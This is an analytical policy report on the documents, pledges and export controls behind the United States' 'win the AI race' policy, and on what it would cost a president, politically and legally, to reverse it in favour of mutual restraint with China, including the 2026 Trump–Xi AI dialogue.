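# The political cost of reversing the "win the AI race" policy of the United States

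## The documents and pledges behind the race policy

The race policy of the United States is the set of executive documents, pledges and controls that presidents use to try to keep the country ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). Joe Biden, a Democrat, and Donald Trump, the Republican who succeeded him in January 2025, built the policy, which has four main parts. The oldest is export controls, the rules that require a company to get a government license to sell advanced AI chips abroad. Biden's administration began to apply them to AI chips bound for China in October 2022, and they have changed more often than the other parts. Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Trump presented Stargate, a private venture to build data centers, in January 2025, and his White House published a national AI plan that July.

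A later president might instead want mutual restraint, meaning limits on developing or using AI that the United States and China both accept, from shared testing rules to a complete halt. How hard that change would be depends partly on what form the four existing commitments take. None is a treaty or an act of Congress, though an act of Congress authorizes the export controls.

### Biden's memorandum, NSM-25

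President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. It is an executive directive, which a president can issue without a vote of Congress. Biden addressed it to the vice president and more than twenty other officials, including the secretaries of state, defense and commerce and the director of the National Security Agency. A classified annex covers matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI.

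The public text of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has three objectives. The first is that "the United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI." The other two are to use AI for national security, with safeguards, and to build a stable framework for governing AI internationally. Biden argued that a government too slow to adopt AI would lose ground to "strategic competitors", and that giving up the technological edge would harm American security and weaken democratic norms abroad. He did not name China in the public text, but nearly all readers would have understood that he meant it.

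Most of the memorandum is a list of tasks with deadlines. Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to bring foreign AI specialists into the country. He told the White House chief of staff to coordinate faster permits for data centers and their power supply. He gave the intelligence agencies 180 days to find the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could disrupt.

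Biden presented safety testing as one way to stay ahead. He assigned it to the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models (general-purpose systems near the cutting edge) before their release. It would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts without human direction, or automate the making of other models with the same abilities. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would run classified tests of cyber and nuclear risks. Companies could choose whether to take part in any of this testing. If the institute found a danger, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but the memorandum gave it no power to stop a release.

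In NSM-25, Biden recalled that the United States had helped found the nonproliferation regimes for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and wrote that AI too would need "new global norms and coordination mechanisms". He gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting them, including "guidance on engaging with competitors". The White House came no closer than that in the memorandum to proposing talks with China, and it did not specify what the talks would be for. A president who wanted mutual restraint could still find some support in that phrase, and more in the statement that American success would be measured not only by preeminence in technology but also by leadership in developing global norms.

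### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

On his first day in office, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order under which Biden had issued NSM-25. The memorandum remained in place until the Trump administration replaced it in 2026. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order is little more than a page long, and its one-sentence policy section makes it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that policy. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it.

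The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan bears the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, then secretary of state and acting national security adviser. It opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", then compares the contest to the space race and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". A quotation from Trump at the front of the plan sets the goal higher, at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the accompanying press release, the White House (2025) counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan, and Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable".

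The actions fall under three headings, or pillars.

- **Innovation.** Agencies should look for regulations that hinder AI and repeal them, and should weigh a state's AI laws when they hand out discretionary AI funding. The government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It should also encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.
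- **Infrastructure.** The authors want exemptions from environmental review for data centers, federal land to build them on, a larger electricity grid and more American chip factories.
- **International diplomacy and security.** Here the United States should sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, deny advanced computing power to adversaries, and press allies to copy its export controls. Against allies that fill the gap with sales of their own, the plan's authors suggest secondary tariffs.

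The plan has little legal force despite its martial tone. It describes its content as "policy recommendations", and the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), told its clients that the goals were nonbinding. Many of the entries ask an agency to "explore", "consider" or "convene". Trump or an agency has to issue something else to give any of them force. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed orders on AI exports, permits for data centers and ideological bias in government AI, all of which the White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists. In December 2025 he signed another order, on a national framework for AI policy, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its first sentence again ties American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

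The plan keeps safety testing in a narrower form. It acknowledges that the most powerful systems may pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The center would also check Chinese models for back doors and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends a research program to address this.

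The plan does not mention talks with China. The closest section, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. The plan prefers controls adopted jointly by like-minded countries to relying solely on treaty bodies with a wide membership. It does not forbid a president to negotiate with Beijing, but a president who did so could cite no sentence in it for support and would have to explain many that seem to conflict with that decision.

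### What both administrations wanted

Dropping a commitment that both parties have made may do a president more political damage than dropping one that only one party has made. If only Republicans had promised to win the race, a Democratic president could abandon the promise as a predecessor's mistake and expect his own party to applaud. If both parties have promised it, critics can quote the president's own party back at him. So it matters how much the two administrations had in common.

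The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted the United States to lead in AI. They regarded computing power as the foundation of that lead and wanted faster permits for data centers and the power plants that run them. Biden was already pushing for data centers on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, when he signed an order that the Federal Register published as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Both administrations also wanted to protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and wanted allies to build on American technology or help develop it. They left safety testing to a small office in the Commerce Department that works only with companies that consent.

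The differences lie in what leadership was for and what could go with it.

| | NSM-25 (Biden, October 2024) | AI Action Plan (Trump, July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Lead the development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | "Global dominance"; win the race |
| China | Unnamed; "competitors" | Named as a rival in energy, standards and models |
| Safety testing | Voluntary, before and after release; also covers risks to civil rights | Done with developers; centers on national security risks |
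| Other countries | New global norms; guidance on engaging with competitors | An alliance around American technology; resistance to Chinese influence |
| Foreign talent | Recruiting it is a national security priority | No comparable measure; the stress is on American workers |

The documents all call for American leadership and the computing power to sustain it, but only Trump's call for dominance. That difference would matter to a president who changed course. An agreement with China on testing, or even on a ceiling for the largest models, could leave the United States in the lead, and a Democrat could present it as finally carrying out the third objective of NSM-25. A Republican successor would have more to retract, because such an agreement is much harder to reconcile with "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance.

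Two administrations wrote these texts, and their positions may not match those of their parties, let alone their voters. The overlap makes it likely that a president who reversed the policy would face objections from both sides, but it doesn't show how strong those objections would be.

### Stargate

The government wrote every part of the race policy except Stargate, a new company that would build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, with Sam Altman of OpenAI; Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle; and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

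The sum was $500 billion over four years, but descriptions of how firm it was varied. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) states that the new company "intends to invest" that amount, starting immediately with $100 billion, and that agreements on further sites were still being negotiated. Son called the sum a "goal". In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) said the company would invest "$500 billion at least". Some months later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* described the figure as a "commitment" and tied it to 10 gigawatts of capacity.

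The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. The US government was not among them. What Trump offered was help: he would use "emergency declarations" so that the companies could build their own power plants beside the data centers. In legal form, therefore, Stargate is a pledge by private companies with a president's public blessing. (How much of the money has since arrived is a separate matter.)

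Stargate belongs to the race policy because its backers and Trump presented it that way. OpenAI promised that it would "secure American leadership in AI". Trump called China a competitor and claimed that the money would otherwise have gone abroad, especially to China. Son told him that the partners would not have decided to invest if he had lost the election, and that they aimed to spend the whole sum within his term. Because Trump publicly accepted so much credit for the investment, he or a successor from his party would take part of the blame if a later decision left the buildings without a purpose.

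### Export controls and how the chips rank

While the memorandum and the plan instruct officials, export controls legally bind companies. They are currently based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The Act covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls, writing the rules and deciding on license applications. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also chairs a review in which the Defense Department and other departments take part.

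The seller of an AI chip generally starts by checking the chip's performance, destination and buyer against the bureau's rules. If the rules require a license, the seller applies for one, and the bureau and the other departments judge the application against a stated review policy. Most of the political argument is about that policy. Under a "presumption of denial," officials refuse the license unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception. Under "case-by-case" review, they start without a fixed answer and may still refuse. A president can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

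In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its memory.

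The seller must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Its shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported. Sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries remained subject to the presumption of denial.

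Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The bureau did not need a vote or a public comment period, because the 2018 act exempts such rules from the usual procedure. The change took effect on the day of publication.

The dispute over these chips involves three names from the American company Nvidia: the H20, the H200 and Blackwell. The H20 is the weakest. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market as a reduced version of the H200. It computes slowly for an AI chip but has high memory bandwidth, which makes it useful for running finished models on a large scale. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and nine times the maximum allowed under the ordinary American thresholds. It was Nvidia's second-best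 AI chip when Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let the company sell it to China, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Blackwell generation ranked above it. Trump declined to let Nvidia sell China even the B30A, a Blackwell chip the company had designed for that market, and the January rule covers only the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

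These decisions fit badly with the July 2025 plan, which called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, observes that this part of the plan has not become reality. Courts could not have forced Trump to follow the plan.

### Legal constraint and political cost

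People use the word "commitment" for two kinds of obstacle to changing a policy, legal constraints and political costs. A legal constraint is a law or contract that stops the president from acting, or requires the government to pay if the president acts. A political cost is the support, votes, money or legislative power that a president loses by making a decision the law allows.

On their face, Executive Order 14179, the AI Action Plan and the Stargate announcement would place almost no legal constraint on a later president who wanted to negotiate a training cap with China (an agreed limit on the computing power used to train a single AI model). Like NSM-25, the order ends with a clause that prevents it from creating any right enforceable in court against the United States, so a company that had relied on the policy of dominance could not sue to preserve it. The AI Action Plan consists of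 recommendations, and the Stargate announcement contains no government promise of funding.

The political cost could still be large. Opponents would quote Rubio's word "non-negotiable". Companies that had raised money for data centers expecting ever larger models might turn their lobbyists and donations against the president, and senators who had campaigned on beating China might hold up unrelated bills. Judging whether the companies and senators would do so, and how many voters would care, requires polls, experiments and the record of earlier presidents, rather than the executive orders, statutes and contracts that bear on the legal question.

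A political risk can also become a legal constraint on the president. Members of Congress who distrust a president's dealings with Beijing can write an export control into the NDAA, and if they have the votes to override a veto, the president has to obey it.

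## What would count as a reversal

In this report, a reversal is a decision to give up at least one aim of the race policy. NSM-25 committed the country to leading the development of safe AI. Executive Order 14179 added "global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan added winning the race and denying advanced computing power to adversaries. An agreement with China on AI would not count as a reversal if it left all of these aims in place.

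A president can give up one of the policy's aims openly, by revoking the text that states it. A president can also leave the text in place but accept an obligation that no government could meet while still pursuing that aim. A measure counts as a reversal, whatever its merits, if the president could not carry it out in full while honestly pursuing all of the policy's aims.

### Changes that fall short of a reversal

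An exception exempts some cases from a rule but leaves the rule in place. The January 2026 rule on the H200 is a debatable example. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licenses for one class of chips but kept refusing them for the faster Blackwell generation, so the aim of denying China advanced computing power survived in a weaker form. If the exceptions grew to cover nearly every chip that Chinese companies wanted, that aim would be gone, even though no single license had ended it.

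A suspension stops something for a limited time. In June 2026, the Trump administration stalled the release of new Anthropic models without giving up its aim of leading the world in AI. An agreement with China to pause the largest training runs for six months would also be a suspension. If the pause instead lasted until both governments agreed to resume, Beijing could prolong it by refusing, and a president could not honestly call it a delay.

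Non-enforcement means officials leave a rule in place but stop applying it. The bureau could, for instance, approve chip sales without checking whether the Chinese buyers screen their own customers. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, and later officials could resume enforcement without writing a new rule. Non-enforcement is a poor basis for mutual restraint because China would have little reason to limit itself in return for a change it could not verify or rely on.

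A president would be most tempted to reinterpret "winning". The 2025 order ties dominance to human flourishing, so a president could argue that victory had always meant safe and widely used American AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tried something similar after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Semafor reported that he announced talks with the other "AI superpower" about keeping models away from non-state actors, and insisted in the same interview that America remained "the undisputed leader in the world". Reinterpretation works as long as the United States can still try to stay ahead, but not once the government has promised not to use an advantage it has.

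### A ladder of mutual restraint

"Mutual restraint" covers measures that differ enormously in what they demand. From the least demanding to the most, they are:

1. An incident channel, through which each government can warn or question the other when an AI system causes serious trouble. It limits nothing that either side may build.
2. Shared testing standards. The two governments agree on which dangerous abilities to test for, such as help with biological weapons, and on how to run the tests. They may also exchange results.
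3. Limits on military use, such as a rule that a human must make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.
4. A training cap.
5. A halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

Since September 2026, Trump has used "super intelligence" as his name for AI in general, so a "super intelligence dialogue" in his sense could be about chatbots.

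Governments do not have to take these steps in order. The United States and China held official AI talks in May 2024, and according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, these led later that year to an agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The two countries agreed to this limit on military use without having an incident channel or shared testing standards.

A training cap, the most technical of the five, limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips about as fast as the H200, which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of full speed. Half as many chips would take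 180 days. To tell whether a company had respected the cap, an inspector would therefore need to know what the chips were doing and for how long, as well as how many there were.

The table compares each step with the four parts of the race policy. It includes NSM-25, which the Trump administration has replaced, because critics of a Democratic president could still quote it.

| | NSM-25 | Order 14179 and AI Action Plan | Stargate | Export controls |
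|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict |
| Shared testing standards | No conflict | Some: the plan resists Chinese influence over standards | Slight, if tests delay new models | Slight: some technical exchanges might need a license |
| Limits on military use | No conflict if they resemble its own safeguards | Depends on the limit | No conflict | No conflict |
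| Training cap | Some: it weakens the lead in computing power | Direct, if the cap is low enough to matter | Serious for training, little for running models | Can support the cap or be the price of it |
| Halt to superintelligence | Some: the memorandum calls for leadership in *safe* AI | Direct | Serious | Can support the halt or be the price of it |

### Where the conflicts lie

Drafting testing standards jointly with Beijing would conflict with the AI Action Plan. The plan calls for the Commerce Department's testing center to examine Chinese models for back doors and Communist Party propaganda, and for the United States to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set international rules. A president could reduce the conflict by limiting the standards to a few dangers that both governments fear and leaving out questions of political content.

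The conflicts with Stargate and the export controls are smaller, because neither would force the United States to give up its lead. A failed test might delay a model that OpenAI expected to sell, and American testers who explained their methods in detail might have to share controlled technology.

Whether a military limit counts as a reversal depends on its wording. The United States could have the best military AI in the world and still require an officer to approve each major attack. But if it agreed to ban a whole class of weapons in which it was ahead, it would give up dominance in that field. So far, the more ambitious proposals have found little support, even among specialists who favor talks. A commentary from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rejects a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic and recommends that the United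 States and China look for red lines both can accept.

Whether a training cap would count as a reversal depends almost entirely on how high it is. A cap far above anything companies plan to train would restrict nobody for years, and a president could sign it without giving up any aim. A cap low enough to hold American companies back would stop the United States from using its larger supply of chips for larger training runs. This would conflict only partly with NSM-25, because American companies might still stay ahead through better methods or better use of AI. But a country that has promised its main rival to stop at the same limit is not pursuing "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance.

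The same reasoning applies with more force to a halt. Under the Action Plan the United States is in a race, and a halt would end it before either side had won. NSM-25 leaves slightly more room because it calls for leadership in "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". A president who believed that nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe could argue that building it was never part of the commitment. That is a defensible reading of the text, but it would probably persuade few people who remembered Biden's warning in the same memorandum about losing ground to strategic competitors.

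Either of the upper two steps would stop Stargate's owners from using its data centers to train ever larger models. They would lose much less if they could rent out the machines to run existing models.

### What a president could keep

A good deal of the race policy would survive even a strict training cap, and some of it would become more useful.

Laboratory security, which both administrations wanted, is the clearest example of a policy that would still make sense after a reversal. Under a cap, each government would have more reason to guard its laboratories, because anyone who stole a model would get the benefit of a training run without carrying it out or having to declare it. Each government would also have some reason to want the other to guard its own laboratories.

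A president would also need the government's model evaluators to judge whether a system that stays under the computing limit is still dangerous, since better training methods can produce a more capable system with the same number of operations. The Commerce Department's center already does this work with companies that volunteer. Under mutual restraint, it would have more to do and would probably need more authority from Congress or the president.

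Data centers could stay too, if they ran existing models. A hospital or software company that uses an AI system every day needs computing power for each answer, and a training cap would not restrict that use. But the same chips in the same building can often both train and run models, so inspectors would need access to records that companies regard as trade secrets, and some of the inspectors might be Chinese. A halt to superintelligence would be harder on data centers than a cap, because companies use finished models to help design new ones, and negotiators might have to restrict some of that use as well.

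A president could point to these overlaps when speaking to people who supported the race policy for practical reasons, since a reversal could still include secure laboratories, tested models and new power plants. It would not satisfy supporters who wanted the United States to be so far ahead in AI that China could not catch up.

Participants in an October 2025 US–China dialogue on the digital economy took a similar view. Their consensus document (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026) describes both countries as treating AI as a source of future competitiveness, and cites the US AI Action Plan and China's "AI Plus" program. The delegations still saw room to cooperate on risks that neither country could handle alone.

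### Why export controls can count either way

Export controls are unilateral rather than mutual, because they restrain China but not the United States. They could still help bring about mutual restraint, though people who favor an agreement disagree about how.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* cites Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks the U.S. government should consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. On this view, a president who had tightened the controls would have more to offer.

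Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA Group warns of the opposite effect in the same article. Responding to an Anthropic policy memo that called for both sharper denial and deeper engagement on safety, he argues that a strategy which publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". If he is right, the controls may erode the goodwill a president would need to trade them.

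It is also unclear how much Beijing values the chips on offer. Bessent acknowledged in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a license, as they tried to build their own. Permission to buy a chip that China is hardly ordering is a weak concession. Beijing may care more about Blackwell chips, or about the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

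Whether a change in the controls is a reversal therefore depends on the aim in question. A president who sold China the best American chips would give up the aim of denial, whether the sale was meant to win China's agreement to a training cap or only to make money, with no restraint on either side. But a president could keep every control in force during talks, or use the controls afterward to make cheating on a cap harder, without giving up denial.

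### September to November 2026

The three months from September 2026 are a good test of the definition because Trump appeared to change his position twice. He and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing in May to set up an official AI dialogue, but nothing on guardrails had been signed by September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In mid-September Trump told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary (Associated Press in Arab News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026) but did not want to cede the American edge to China.

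On September 22, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American technology was "second to none", according to Roll Call's transcript. He then rejected international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme" to control it, and compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Roytburg (2026) also notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported the call.

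Xi arrived in Washington the next day. By the time he left, the two governments had agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and each had recorded the agreement in its own document. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold its next exchange by November. The Chinese government's list appeared a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Its seventh item describes the same dialogue and channel in nearly the same words.

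The main difference between the White House's account and the Chinese list is the name for AI. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

The two accounts therefore agree, but there was little of substance to agree on. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. Another commentary from Tsinghua CISS complains that Beijing had set out no clear public agenda for the dialogue and was leaving the Americans to shape it.

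None of this was a reversal, because Trump had abandoned no stated aim. He could use the new channel and still seek dominance. Strictly speaking, the channel did not even contradict his UN speech. He had rejected oversight by international bodies, and a few days later he accepted a way to talk to one other government, which gained no power over American companies. The tone had certainly changed, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, was right to draw attention to the contrast.

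The results of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, are less clear because accounts differ. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), only Xi speaks about AI, saying the two countries should coordinate against its safety risks and keep it under human control. The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but no agreement on AI.

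Bessent went further than either leader. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. The scope of the agreement is uncertain because his remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), refer first to any military decision and then to "major military actions", which would leave out many decisions. Voice of America (2026) did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

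If both governments did accept such a rule, they went beyond an incident channel to a limit on military use. That still would not be a reversal, and Bessent was careful not to present it as one. He said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including those they rent in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the two leaders left open.

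The autumn meetings therefore offer little evidence about how much a reversal would hurt a president politically. Trump asked supporters of the race policy to accept a telephone line, some talks and an unwritten rule about soldiers. Even if they accepted these calmly, they might not accept a training cap.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they put the "joint guardrails" in writing there and confine them to testing or military decisions, the aims of the race policy will remain intact. A limit on training low enough to stop American companies from building their next models would be a reversal, even if the White House called it a victory.

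## What a president can undo by signature

If a president accepted a low training cap, the stated aims of the race policy would be the easiest part of the old position to remove. Executive orders, national security memoranda and action plans are a president's instructions to the executive branch. The president who issued them can change them at any time, and so can any successor.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in a 2000 opinion that a presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever its heading. It also concluded that both stay in force under a new president until that president revokes them.

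Courts rarely stop a president from undoing policy by signature. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to consult the public before changing a regulation and lets courts review their reasons, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the act does not cover the president. A president can still lose in court when an agency carries out the reversal. In 2020 the Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending DACA, which protects from deportation immigrants who arrived as children, partly because the Department of Homeland Security had not considered how far people relied on the program. An AI company could try a similar argument if an agency withdrew a benefit the company had been counting on. It would find little support in Executive Order 14179 or the AI Action Plan, which mostly set goals for officials.

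### The replacement of NSM-25

In January 2025, *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) described three ways for Trump to get rid of NSM-25 without Congress. He could sign a new memorandum, address it in an executive order, or quietly tell the heads of the security agencies to stop carrying it out. He left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months, longer than many people expected, and for most of that time his own statement of American aims was in force alongside Biden's.

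Trump signed the replacement on June 5, 2026. One sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Trump also told the agencies to rewrite their policies to match the new text. By then most of the deadlines in NSM-25 had passed, and rescinding it could not undo work officials had already finished.

Trump restored much of the old content in different words. He ordered a plan to give the security agencies enough computing power, partnerships to protect AI companies from foreign theft, and standard methods for testing AI systems. He kept the effort to recruit specialists but relied on special pay rules and a reserve of outside experts rather than immigration. He also stated the aim of staying ahead more emphatically, promising "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

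Trump also removed a framework that accompanied NSM-25 and listed uses of AI that the security agencies could not adopt. According to the law firm Covington, one item prohibited removing human oversight from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had put no comparable framework in its place. But he gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, which could restore some of the limits. Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi on human control of nuclear weapons was separate from the framework, but Trump had removed a domestic rule that matched it.

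The new memorandum also omits NSM-25's request for guidance on "engaging with competitors", which was the closest NSM-25 came to proposing talks with China. Trump instead asked the State Department for a strategy to work with allies against threats from foreign AI. A president who wanted mutual restraint would find less support in the new memorandum than in the old one, but could revoke the new one just as easily.

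Shaw had predicted much of this. He expected Trump to drop the provisions on bias and keep or expand the ones on foreign threats and infrastructure. He thought the testing provisions might survive because they placed no requirements on companies. He also thought Trump might find it simpler to repeal the whole document and replace the parts he wanted to keep, which is roughly what happened.

The reaction was fairly mild, and people disagreed about whether much had changed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* called NSM-25 an "outdated document" that had burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. But in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz finds "more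 continuity than change". Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA), stresses in the same analysis that testing has moved from a civilian standards body to the security agencies, which no longer treat it as voluntary for their suppliers.

Horowitz helped write the earlier policies, so he may be inclined to see continuity with them. But Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, did not see "a dramatic break" either, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

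Most of the attention went to a contract dispute. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In the new memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may have the ability to disable a system the military depends on.

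Critics argued about civil liberties, contracts and trust in the administration. They had no reason to dispute whether the United States should stay ahead of China, because Biden and Trump both wanted that. Trump's experience shows that a president can replace one statement of the race policy with another with little political damage. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen to a president who abandoned the aim of staying ahead.

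### Two faster withdrawals

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, along with dozens of other orders and memoranda. The order was less than fifteen months old. Unlike NSM-25, it imposed duties on private companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. The law firm Linklaters took the revocation as a signal that Trump wanted lighter regulation.

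The reporting duty ended with the order it depended on. The 1950 law did not change, so a later president could try to impose the duty again if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. The duty is a useful precedent for a training cap, which would need reports of this kind.

The AI diffusion rule was a regulation, but it was undone almost as easily as an instruction to officials. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in Biden's last week or so in office. The rule let companies export advanced chips fairly freely to 18 close partners, limited how much computing power they could sell to most other countries, and blocked almost all such sales to China and other adversaries. It also required a license to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models.

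Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, leaving the formal notice for later. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule, so Trump pleased a powerful company by dropping it. A president who gave up the race would displease many of the same people.

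Regulations are usually much harder to undo. An agency has to publish a proposal, read the comments, explain its decision and defend it against anyone who sues. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from these requirements and from ordinary court review. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows, but it normally can't win by showing that they gave poor reasons or consulted nobody.

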